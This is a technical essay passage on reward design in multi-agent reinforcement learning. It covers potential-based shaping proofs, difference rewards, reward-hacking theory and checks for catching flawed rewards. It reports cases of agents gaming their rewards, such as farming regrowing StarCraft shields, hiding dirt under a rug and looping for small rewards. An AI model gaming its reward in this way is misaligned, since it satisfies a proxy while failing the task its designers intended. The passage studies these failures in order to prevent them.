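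PAIRED's rewards were already opposed, which is what subtraction is meant to achieve. In the published algorithm, the adversary and antagonist both receive the gap, and the protagonist receives its negative. Dennis and colleagues' proof treats the first two as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. It shows that the protagonist learns to minimise its worst-case regret if both sides reach their best strategies and the adversary and antagonist coordinate fully. Their cooperation is therefore part of the design. The robotics task went wrong because the adversary could help the antagonist without giving both agents the same test.

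*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the rewards differently, with both agents maximising their own returns and only the adversary receiving the gap. The problem would remain, because the adversary would still gain from treating the agents differently and the antagonist would still benefit from an easier task.

Training can also stall when there is too little cooperation. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't continue to train the protagonist. Once the protagonist matches the antagonist, harder tasks no longer produce a gap between them.

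The adversary can also exploit the way Dennis and colleagues measured the gap. They subtracted the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score over several attempts. They found that this reduced noise, but it also rewards luck. If both agents succeed half the time at a task of pure chance, the best of four attempts averages 0.94, while the average attempt scores 0.5. The adversary then earns 0.44 even though neither agent is better.

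A direct way to prevent unequal treatment would be to fix the sequence of forces before the episode and apply it to both agents, but the adversary could then no longer respond to what a robot does. Another way is to remove the antagonist. *PACE* (2026) describes Prioritized Level Replay, which stores earlier levels and chooses among them by how much the agent is likely to learn. Its developers wanted to avoid the inefficiency of training a second agent, but without that agent the level designer also has no partner to favour.

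## Reward terms that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Designers fixed many of the rewards in these games with game-specific rules, such as giving a reward only once or only while soup is cooking. Ng, Harada and Russell, whose 1999 paper retold the story of the footballers that kept touching the ball, proved that designers can add a certain form of shaping reward in any environment without changing which policy is best.

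### A score for every state

The designer first gives every state s a score P(s), its potential. Promising states should have a high potential, although the theorem holds for any choice. When the environment moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives this on top of the task's own reward:

F(s, s′) = γP(s′) − P(s)

γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with F if and only if it is optimal without F.

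Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, restate the theorem and give a short proof, which adds up F along an episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards have a discounted total of

[γP(s₁) − P(s₀)] + γ[γP(s₂) − P(s₁)] + γ²[γP(s₃) − P(s₂)] + …

The term γP(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²P(s₂), and every later term. In a task that never ends, all that remains is −P(s₀):

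return with shaping = return without shaping − P(s₀)

The agent's policy does not affect where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy does not change.

With γ = 1, an agent that leaves a state and returns to it receives a total of zero from F, whatever it did in between. This rules out the kind of loop described in Parr's lecture slides from Brown University, which use a simulated bicycle as an example. A designer who wants the rider to reach a distant goal adds a reward for staying balanced, and the agent may learn to ride in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. If balance is used as a potential instead, the agent receives nothing for staying upright and a negative reward for falling over.

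The form is also necessary, in a limited sense. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that for a shaping reward of any other form, there may be some environment and task reward where it changes the solution. It could still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer would have to show that for that game.

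### One cycle of damage and regrowth

For a StarCraft battle, let P be minus the enemy's remaining health and shields. The imaginary enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points has lost its shield, so P = −100. Suppose the shield regrows in a single step, the team shoots it down in the next, and then kills the enemy. With γ = 0.99:

| Step | P before | P after | F | F after discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
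| Shield regrows | −100 | −150 | −48.5 | −48.50 |
| Team shoots the shield down | −150 | −100 | +51.0 | +50.49 |
| Team kills the enemy | −100 | 0 | +100.0 | +98.01 |
| Total | | | | 100.00 |

Killing the enemy immediately also earns 100, so the cycle gains nothing.

The first two rows add up to a small profit of 1.99, but the team would have earned the same by standing still for two steps, because at P = −100 each idle step gives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. Either way, the kill comes two steps later and is worth 1.99 less, so the total is still 100. On the figures that StarCraft players quote, where a cycle takes 70 steps, the team earns 50.5 during the cycle and 49.5 for the kill, which also adds up to 100. Waiting does reduce the value of winning, because that reward also comes later.

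SMAC's setting for signed changes, which subtracts points when shields recover, comes close to this but leaves out the γ. Its reward is P(s′) − P(s), which equals F plus (1 − γ)P(s′). The extra term subtracts 1 per cent of the enemy's remaining health and shields at every step, so farming loses points and the team has a reason to do damage early. This is probably harmless in most battles, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

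### The end of an episode

Battles do end, and then the terms no longer all cancel. After N steps, the added rewards total

γᴺP(s_N) − P(s₀)

The leftover term γᴺP(s_N) depends on the state in which the episode ends, and therefore on the policy. To guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged, the designer has to set P to zero in every state where an episode can end.

Take a team that can choose between two plans against the same enemy. A win is worth 200 points, and we can ignore discounting and the constant P(s₀):

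| Plan | Chance of winning | Enemy health and shields left after a defeat | Value if P = 0 at the end | Value if P stays as it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 60% | 150 | 120 | 120 − 0.4 × 150 = 60 |
| Reckless | 50% | 10 | 100 | 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 95 |

The careful plan wins more often, but if the designer forgets the condition, the reckless plan has the higher return. This is because the team loses reward for all the enemy health remaining when it is defeated.

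When a team loses to an enemy with 100 points left, the condition makes P jump from −100 to 0 on the last step, so the team receives +100 for being defeated. A programmer might well mistake this reward for a bug and delete it, but it stops damage in a lost battle from affecting the total shaping reward. Before discounting, that total is 150 points whether the team wins, loses or never fires a shot, so only the reward for winning separates good policies from bad ones.

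The football Checkpoint reward breaks this condition, because a team keeps what it collected for moving the ball forward even when the attack fails.

### Why a constant total still helps

An agent can still learn from a reward with a fixed total, because it receives different parts of that reward after different actions and learns from each step as it happens.

Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner a better starting guess. Compare two Q-learning agents. One starts with all its estimates at zero and receives F. The other receives no shaping, but starts with Q(s, a) = P(s) for every action a. After the same step, the bracket in the first agent's learning rule contains

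r + γP(s′) − P(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent's bracketed term has the same value, because its estimates already include the potentials. Both agents therefore correct their estimates by the same amount at every step, and the estimates always differ by exactly P(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so the agents rank the actions identically and behave identically. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents learning at the same time.

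This shaping also lets a team learn before its first win. Without it, the team's value table stays full of zeros, because the correction after every step is 0 + 0 − 0. Suppose the potential is the negative of the enemy's health and shields, which start at 150 points in total. A shot that takes off the first 10 points then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−140) + 150 = 11.4, while a miss gives 1.5, so the agent can tell the two apart the first time it hits.

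A single tabular Q-learner will correct a bad starting guess if it explores for long enough, so a poor potential slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Agents with neural networks and limited training have no such guarantee, because the theorem is about which policy is best, and they may finish training with a much worse one.

### Several learners and the wrong equilibrium

When several agents learn, each one's best policy depends on what the others do, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, even if the agents have different potentials or some have none.

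The proof reuses the single-agent argument. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent task. Shaping lowers its return by P(s₀) whichever policy it picks, so its best replies to the others stay the same. Since this is true for every agent, shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged.

But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Suppose two soldiers each choose whether to advance or hold, and both receive the same reward one step later:

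| | Partner advances | Partner holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance | 10 | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | 6 |

Both soldiers advancing is an equilibrium. Both holding is another, because a soldier that advances alone gets 0 instead of 6. If the partner advances with probability q, advancing earns 10q on average and holding earns 6(1 − q), so advancing is better when q is above 0.375. For beginners that choose at random, q is 0.5, so advancing earns 5 and holding earns 3, and they should drift towards the better equilibrium.

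Now a cautious designer gives a potential of 8 to the state that follows when both hold, and 0 to every other state. With γ = 1, the soldiers receive:

| Joint choice | On entering the next state | At the end | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both advance | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both hold | +8 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 6 |
| One advances, one holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals haven't changed, so neither have the equilibria. But the 8 points arrive a step before the final reward. Q-learning therefore raises its estimate for holding the first time both soldiers hold, whereas the first time both advance, it raises only the value of the state they reached. The estimate for advancing stays at 0 until a later episode. Until then, holding has the higher estimate and both soldiers hold more often.

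If q, the chance that the partner advances, falls below 0.375 before the soldiers' value estimates become accurate, both soldiers keep holding. At q = 0.1, for example, advancing is worth 1 and holding is worth 5.4. Neither soldier can then gain by advancing alone, even after both have learned that holding together is worth only 6.

Devlin and Kudenko found the same effect in an experiment. In their game, the first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 points and a risky one, where both agents must then pick the same one of two actions. If they match they earn 10, and if they don't they lose 10. Each version ran 100 times for 100,000 episodes:

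| Added reward | What the agents learned |
| --- | --- |
| None | To match in the risky branch, 72% of the time |
| Potential that is highest after a match | To match, 100% of the time |
| Potential that is highest after a mismatch | The safe branch, with 0% matching |
| Ordinary bonuses of 10 for the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch | To mismatch |

Devlin and Kudenko intended the potential that is highest after a mismatch to teach agents to mismatch. It failed because mismatching isn't an equilibrium, but it still did harm by making the risky branch look dangerous. The agents settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, whereas agents without shaping took 29,000 to settle on anything, so someone who looked only at learning speed might have preferred the worse potential.

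The ordinary bonuses changed the game's payoffs. A mismatch earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 points and a match earned 10 + 10 = 20, so mismatching was the better choice under the reward the agents were given.

In this game, agents in the worse equilibrium lose only 1 point out of 10. On SMAC's corridor map, where one soldier gains nothing by retreating to the passage alone, agents in the worse equilibrium lose a battle they could have won. A potential based on enemy health would remove any reason to farm damage there, but it would still lead untrained agents to fight in the open.

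### A sound addition to a flawed reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task's own reward, so it doesn't fix any flaws in that reward. If SMAC kept its damage reward and added F to it, a team could still earn 50 points by letting a shield regrow and shooting it down again. To prevent this, the designer has to replace the damage reward with F and keep winning as the task's own reward.

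*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a single cleaning robot to demonstrate the problem. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. Osei trained the robot on changes in the sensor's count plus a potential based on the robot's distance from the nearest dirt or the bin. The potential helped the robot learn to find dirt, but the robot then hid two patches under the rug and delivered none to the bin.

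Osei's repair was a penalty of 2 for each patch the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. Removing a patch from the sensor's view earns 1, so hiding a patch now produced a net loss. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. It's hard to attribute this to the penalty alone, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of cleaning without exploits. The method also requires knowing the exploits in advance. In this small world, Osei could list every way for dirt to disappear from the sensor's view and show that the penalised events account for the entire gap between the sensor's count and actual deliveries, but no such list is available for a StarCraft battle.

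### Difference rewards

Potential-based shaping spreads reward over time but doesn't show which agent earned it. Difference rewards solve this credit assignment problem. With G as the team's score:

reward for agent i = G(everyone acts) − G(agent i is absent or takes a default action)

The default action might be to stand still. Agent i's actions can't change the subtracted score, so if switching to a different action raises its own reward by 3, the team's score also rises by 3, and the agent can't raise its reward by lowering the team's score.

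The subtraction also makes the signal much clearer. Suppose an agent adds 5 points of damage when it shoots, while luck makes its teammates' damage vary between 0 and 40. Under a team reward, the agent has to detect its 5 points in a total that can vary by 40 because of its teammates. Subtracting the teammates' part leaves only the agent's 5 points.

Working out what would have happened takes extra computation. If G has a simple formula, this means one more calculation per agent per step. If an action has later consequences, it means simulating the rest of the battle without that action. For five agents and a battle of 100 steps, rerunning the remainder from every step takes 5 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 25,250 simulated steps. COMA avoids these simulations by using a learned critic, so the credit is only as good as the critic's predictions.

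Looking just one step ahead takes little computation but misses delayed effects. When a Medivac heals a soldier, the team does no more damage at that step than it would have otherwise, so the Medivac's immediate difference reward is zero. The benefit comes later, when the soldier is still alive to shoot. More generally, Kapoor and colleagues point out that methods like COMA divide credit among agents but don't solve the problem of delayed rewards.

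Difference rewards also inherit any flaw in the team's score. Under SMAC's absolute-value rule, if a lone soldier does 5 points of damage while other enemy shields recover by 10, the team's reward falls from 10 to 5. The soldier's difference reward is −5, so it learns to hold its fire and let the shields recover. The ordinary team reward also encourages this, but less clearly. Better credit assignment may therefore help agents find this exploit sooner.

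### How rarely a proxy is safe

Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change how policies rank. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) showed that a reward usually can't rank policies differently without favouring a worse policy over a better one in some cases.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two rewards hackable, for a given set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return under one reward and lower it under the other. The rewards are unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. The paper's main theorem applies when the set contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with all its slight variations. If neither reward gives every policy in such a set the same return, and the two rewards are unhackable, they must rank all the policies in the set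 identically. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone, with any probabilities.

Suppose policies differ only in how many battles they win, w, and how much damage they do, d. The intended objective is w, and the proxy is w + 0.01d. A change of policy that adds 100 points of damage but loses half a win raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the objective by 0.5. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, some version of this trade is always available, perhaps on the scale of 1 point of damage for 0.005 of a win. Reducing the weight on damage changes the size of the trade, but the trade disappears only when the weight is zero.

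The same reasoning applies to real tasks, because a policy's expected return is always a sum of how often it reaches each situation, after discounting, weighted by the reward there. If two such sums use different rewards, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other, unless one sum is a rescaled version of the other across the available policies.

This result is less damaging to dense rewards than it sounds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict, as Skalse and colleagues also acknowledged. A single misranked pair of policies anywhere in the set makes a proxy hackable, even if both are too poor for any competent learner to end up with. The theorem also doesn't show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or how much the team would lose if it did. SMAC's damage reward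 is hackable under this definition, but QMIX still won nearly every battle on several maps with shields.

The outlook is better when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. In the corrected version, for any reward there is another that ranks the policies differently without reversing the order of any two or treating them all as equal. This holds as long as the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each one reaches each situation, don't all lie on one line.

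In the StarCraft example, suppose one team wins cleanly with a return of 20, another farms shields and loses with a return of 22, and a third plays at random and loses with a return of 3. The farming team makes the reward hackable. Without that team, the reward is unhackable on the other two policies. This result doesn't cover policies that training hasn't found yet, which are usually the ones designers worry about.

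### Learning the potential

Choosing a good potential takes knowledge of the game, so researchers have tried to learn one during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, noted that the existing proofs assume a state's potential never changes. If a state's potential is 5 when the agent enters it and 8 when the agent leaves, the agent gains 5γ on entry and loses 8γ on exit, discounted to the start of the first step, and the two no longer cancel. Storing the potential at entry and subtracting that same value on exit restores the cancellation.

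Modern training systems make it harder to guarantee that reward terms leave the best behaviour unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training, and examines when such guarantees still hold with replay buffers and reward normalisation. A replay buffer stores old experience for reuse, so it may hold rewards calculated from a potential the system has since replaced.

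### Dividing up the final result

Return redistribution takes the single reward at the end of an episode and divides it among the earlier steps. In Kapoor and colleagues' method, TAR², a neural network learns one set of weights that divides the reward over time and another that divides each step's share among the agents. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the shares add up to the original reward, and a team can't increase its total by repeating a profitable step unless doing so improves the final result.

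Kapoor and colleagues go further and claim that TAR² is a form of potential-based shaping, which would mean that it preserves the optimal policy. The proof sets γ = 1 and defines the potential at each step as the episode's final result multiplied by the weights so far. The potential therefore depends on how the episode ends, so the same position can have different potentials in different episodes. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end. The added rewards therefore lack the property the theorem relies on, which is that their total is the same for every policy.

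For an individual agent this could matter. Under the published formula, each agent receives the original reward plus its share of the redistributed one. If the result is R and the agent's share of the credit is c, its undiscounted total is R(1 + c):

| Team result R | Agent's share c | Agent's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 27 |

The agent receives more reward in the second episode, although the team did worse. Fixing every agent's share would remove this incentive, but it would also make it pointless to work out who contributed what.

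The experiment doesn't test for this. The reported results cover one SMAClite map, where five Marines face six, and they compare average rewards instead of win rates. TAR² did better than two earlier methods of dividing up the final reward, but worse than SMAClite's own hand-made dense reward. TAR² divided up that same dense reward, summed and given at the end, so on a map with shields it would also have passed on any reward the team had gained by farming.

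### Learning a reward from rankings

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the task's reward with a learned one. The system alternates between two phases. Agents first train on the current learned reward. The system then picks pairs of short stretches of play, checks which one in each pair earned more of the original sparse reward, and adjusts the learned reward so that it ranks each pair the same way.

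Abboud and Gal prove that a learned reward preserves the Nash equilibria if the environment is deterministic and, for each agent and any fixed policies of the others, the learned reward ranks every possible course of play as the original does. Determinism matters because a ranking doesn't capture how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 1.5. An agent should take a certain 1 over an even chance of 0 or 1.5, which averages 0.75. If a learned reward gives the same outcomes 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the gamble averages 5 and becomes the better choice. The agents in the experiments choose their actions at random from learned probabilities, so each agent still faces chance through its partners' actions, even in a deterministic environment.

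The training procedure doesn't ensure the first condition either. It compares stretches of 16 steps, but in most experiments the sparse reward arrived only every 20 steps, so some stretches contained none to compare.

In the experiments, 8, 16 or 32 agents had to find their way around a grid with obstacles, with a new destination each time they arrived. The original reward was 0.01 for each step onto a marked point along a suggested route. Abboud and Gal delayed this reward to make it sparse, but measured performance by the undelayed total. These are the results for 16 agents with IPPO:

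| Training reward | Total of the original reward |
| --- | --- |
| Delayed reward only | 1,213 |
| Delayed reward plus a potential based on distance | 1,307 |
| ARMS | 2,156 |

However, the 16 ARMS agents together reached only about 0.002 destinations per step, or one every two episodes. They had learned to step back and forth, which earned them the small reward about half the time.

Abboud and Gal attribute this to too little exploration, and raising the exploration setting did help. The 16 agents then reached about eight destinations per episode, and 32 agents reached about 30. With MAPPO and eight agents, raising the setting made almost no difference. Abboud and Gal give arrival rates only for ARMS, so it's unclear whether agents trained on the delayed reward alone reached more destinations or fewer.

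Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because the original reward function also rewards stepping back and forth. A learned reward that met the ranking condition perfectly would have kept that incentive.

### A separate learned reward for each agent

Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave each agent its own network for producing additional rewards from what it could observe. These networks don't have to take the form of a potential, so no theorem protects the best policy. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding:

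| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAPPO, with a shared critic | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| IPPO, with independent learners | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent learners with learned rewards | −24.20 | 0.89 |

The learned rewards made no statistically significant difference to the independent learners. Akella concludes that better rewards can't make up for a lack of central coordination during training. That conclusion is broad for a study with one task, one reward-network design and three runs per method. Akella lists the single task and single design among the study's limitations.

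In the same table, MAPPO had by far the highest reward but covered the fewest landmarks. Akella takes this as a sign of sophisticated teamwork, in which agents position themselves to keep the total distance small. But the environment's own reward consists of negative distances and collision penalties, so it can't exceed zero. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must include some of the hand-made bonuses that all three methods received for covering landmarks and for getting close to them. Since MAPPO covered so few landmarks, it may have been collecting the bonus for getting close. Reporting the environment's reward separately from the bonuses would show whether MAPPO's agents were better at the task or only at earning the bonuses.

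## Comparing the cases and testing a reward before use

The table brings together the main exploits in these games, along with a few that designers guarded against before anyone reported them.

| Case | What earned reward | What agents did | At fault | Fix | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft, shields | Damage | Let shields regrow and shot them down again | Reward | A patch of unknown form; a setting that subtracts regrowth | Recollection, one published training curve |
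| StarCraft, boundary | Winning | Left the battlefield so that the built-in AI fought for them | Simulator | New boundary logic | Recollection |
| Football, touches | Touching the ball | Tapped it and never attacked | Reward | None known | Retold story |
| Football, switching | Goals, sometimes with checkpoints | Handed control to the built-in AI | Simulator | Removed the action | Designers' report, no figures |
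| MicroRTS | Soldiers, buildings and winning | Kept building and won late or not at all | Reward | Separate learner for the shaped reward; new weights | Experiment, exploit unproven |
| Overcooked | Picking up a dish | Nothing reported | Reward, without its condition | Condition on the bonus | Published rule |
| Hide-and-seek, running | Staying out of sight | Ran away behind a box | Simulator | Walls and a penalty | Experiment |
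| Hide-and-seek, physics | Seeing or staying hidden | Surfed on boxes, pushed ramps through walls | Simulator | None reported | Experiment |
| Tag | Avoiding contact | Nothing reported | Simulator, without a boundary | Penalty for leaving | Code |
| Pursuit | Every hit on prey | Trapped one animal and kept hitting it | Disputed | None | Short description |
| Dota 2 | Gold and experience | Nothing reported | Reward, without subtraction | Subtracted the enemy's reward | Published reward |
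| Sumo | Standing upright | Stood in the ring and did little else | Reward | Phased out the reward | Controlled experiment |
| PAIRED | Gap between two agents' scores | Adversary helped one agent and hindered the other | Both | None reported | Recollection |

The evidence is uneven. Sumo is the only case in which researchers trained agents with and without the suspect reward and then played them against each other. Three rows of the table describe a danger that no one has reported seeing. Researchers who notice an exploit early probably fix it and publish only the corrected version, so the table can't show how common each fault is.

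### Three recurring faults

The most familiar fault is rewarding an event that agents can repeat. They can damage a shield again after it regrows, touch a ball again, put a dish down and pick it back up, or hit prey that survived the last hit. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites earlier single-agent work in which agents in three Atari games repeated a short route to collect a small reward. Designers can fix this by giving the reward only once, subtracting it when the event is undone, or giving it only when the event is useful.

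In Dota 2 and sumo, both sides could collect the dense reward at the same time, which gave them an incentive to prolong the contest without fighting. Subtracting the opponent's reward or phasing out the dense reward remedies this.

The third fault is a boundary that the designers assumed but the simulator didn't enforce. Agents crossed such a boundary in StarCraft and hide-and-seek, and tag has a penalty to stop prey from doing so.

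Several cases fit none of these patterns, and a designer who checked only for the three common faults would have missed them. Surfing and pushing ramps through walls depended on faulty physics inside the arena. The football agents used an action the designers had given them. Agents in MicroRTS couldn't build forever because resources ran out, but the designers had made a soldier worth more than a win. PAIRED went wrong because the adversary was supposed to compare two agents but could treat them differently.

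### Searching for loops

A loop is a sequence of actions that returns the game to the state it started from. The designer can list every event the reward counts, work out how agents could undo each one, and add up the reward for one loop, including any penalties. If the total is positive, agents may have a reason to repeat the loop.

Whether they do depends, as with the StarCraft shields, on the value V of finishing now. A cycle that takes T steps and earns L, discounted to its start, pays when

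L > (1 − γᵀ) V

A ten-step loop with V = 100 has to earn more than 9.6 points at γ = 0.99, but only about 1 point at γ = 0.999. The designer therefore has to check again if anyone raises the discount factor, as OpenAI did while training its Dota agents.

In a very small environment, a computer can find the best policy exactly, and the designer can inspect it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) does this for a game called Hungry Thirsty. A single agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty with 10 per cent probability at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

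One expert in their study proposed these rewards:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the best state has the highest reward and the worst has the lowest. An agent at the water earns 0.3 at most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent arrives without thirst only 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹), and whenever it gets thirsty it has to walk back, losing 1 point per step.

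A StarCraft battle has far too many states for this method, so there the designer has to look for loops by hand.

### Putting three battles in order

Comparing whole episodes is often easier than reasoning about a reward formula. Without training any agents, the designer can write down a few good and bad episodes, calculate the return of each, and check that the better ones score higher.

SMAC's reward for damage, kills and winning is a good example, and it is still in use. For instance, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it.

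Take an invented battle against five Zealots, each with 100 health points and 50 shield points:

- In the quick win, the team kills all five in 60 steps. It earns 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning.
- In the narrow loss, the team kills four, leaves the fifth with 20 health points and dies at step 60. It earns 730 for damage and 40 for kills.
- In the long stalemate, the team shoots down a full shield 24 times and never touches anyone's health. Every shield has grown back when time runs out at step 400. It earns 1,200 for damage.

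The first three columns of figures use a reward that pays only for damage, kills and winning, at three discount factors. The last two change the reward itself, without discounting:

| Episode | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 | Regrowth subtracted | Kills and winning only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick win | 1,000 | 970 | 710 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Narrow loss | 770 | 750 | 580 | 770 | 40 |
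| Long stalemate | 1,200 | 1,050 | 450 | 0 | 0 |

(The discounted figures are rounded to the nearest ten, and assume that the team does damage at a steady rate in the first two battles and shoots down a shield every 14 steps for most of the third.)

Without discounting, the stalemate has a higher return than the win, so the reward fails the test. At γ = 0.99 it passes, because most of the farming happens too late to add much to the return. A designer who tested only at that setting would conclude that the reward was sound, and someone who later trained with γ = 0.999 would get agents that farm. It's safer to test without discounting, or to repeat the test for every discount factor that people are likely to use. Under both alternative rewards, the win has the highest return at γ = 1.

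Before training the cleaning robot, Osei ran a similar test with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One policy hid dirt under rugs and the other carried it to the bin. Their final sensor scores were 24.0 and 23.9, although the first delivered no dirt and the second delivered 3.6 patches on average. After training, the robot also hid dirt.

### Eight checks from self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned comparisons of this kind into a list of eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault:

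1. It contains shaping with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.
2. It ranks two episodes differently from the way people would.
3. It accepts more risk than people would.
4. It encourages a loophole that trained agents have found.

The other four are warning signs. The reward may omit an outcome that matters or count the same outcome twice, its designers may have tuned it by trial and error, or they may not have described the task fully.

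Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten in detail. They judged that 13 of the 19 used shaping. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the returns for a drive that crashes halfway and for a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return.

The risk check catches faults that a simple ordering misses. It compares a safe option with a gamble, and asks how likely success has to be before the two are worth the same. Suppose a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is right. But the gamble breaks even when

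10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.83, so the reward approves of driving even if one trip in six ends in a crash. The two rewards that had passed the ordering test failed this one. Knox and colleagues estimated that none of the nine demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old could manage.

Knox and colleagues discuss the practical objection that if the penalty for crashing is too large, a beginner that crashes constantly may learn never to move. A heavy penalty for allied losses similarly stopped StarCraft agents from fighting. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty as the goal but starting training with a smaller one that grows as the agent improves.

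To find loopholes, they recommend taking an episode with the unwanted behaviour and changing it only enough to remove that behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. A StarCraft designer could take a recorded battle, cut out the waiting and the second round of damage, and compare the two returns.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

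A handful of comparisons can tell a designer that a reward is wrong, but not which of two imperfect rewards is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some episodes, the reward ranks the same episodes by their return, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

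(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The example uses the driving rewards of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, plus a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise. That policy is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than staying parked, although most people would not prefer it. The reward's ranking matches people's on five of the six pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

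Of the three StarCraft battles, win rate ranks the quick win first and the other two as equal defeats. The undiscounted damage reward orders one pair correctly and one incorrectly, so its coefficient is 0. With regrowth subtracted, the reward orders both pairs correctly, but its coefficient is only 0.82 because it also ranks one defeat above the other. Dense rewards are useful early in training because they separate defeats in this way, so a coefficient below 1 isn't always a reason for concern. A person who thinks the narrow loss is better than the stalemate can rank it higher in the reference ranking, which raises the coefficient to 1.

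Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient in tasks that never end, as long as the episodes start from the same distribution of states. They then tested it on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. Each chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, with a ranking of 12 episodes to consult. These are the shares of choices that led to better-performing agents:

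| Help given | Better reward chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Reward functions only | 65% |
| Coefficient as well | 93% |
| Coefficient and a chart of both rankings | 95% |

The improvement is large, but the study made the task easier than it would be in practice. Participants believed that the ranking came from an expert, but it came from the game's own measure of success, which the study also used to judge their choices. A real expert could make mistakes, and producing the ranking takes time that the study didn't count.

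The choice of episodes matters more than their number. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 episodes closely matched scores from 1,200, but Muslimani and colleagues had deliberately varied the behaviour by using partly trained agents with different rewards. If no episode in a StarCraft set contains farming, the damage reward can still score perfectly. A 2026 paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, extends the measure from tuning rewards to learning them, where gaps in the set of episodes would matter just as much.

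### When return and win rate part

Once training starts, the most useful check is to plot the return and the win rate on the same chart. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the clearest published example. It reports on StarCraft agents trained with MA-Trace on the 3s_vs_5z map, where three Stalkers face five Zealots. The team soon won almost every battle, but later the average return rose quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable.

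The paper concludes that the agents had apparently learned to keep enemies alive and damage their shields again after they regrew. It doesn't report how many shields regrew, and the chart shows a single example. Still, it's hard to think of another explanation. A team that wins less often loses victory bonuses, so it can earn more reward only by doing extra damage, which is possible only if the enemy recovers.

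The result also counts against the idea, based on γ = 0.99, that mainly mediocre teams farm shields. At γ = 0.999, waiting 70 steps for a shield to regrow increases a team's return whenever finishing is worth less than about 690 points. A higher discount factor, or faster regrowth than players describe, would explain why a team that already knew how to win began to farm.

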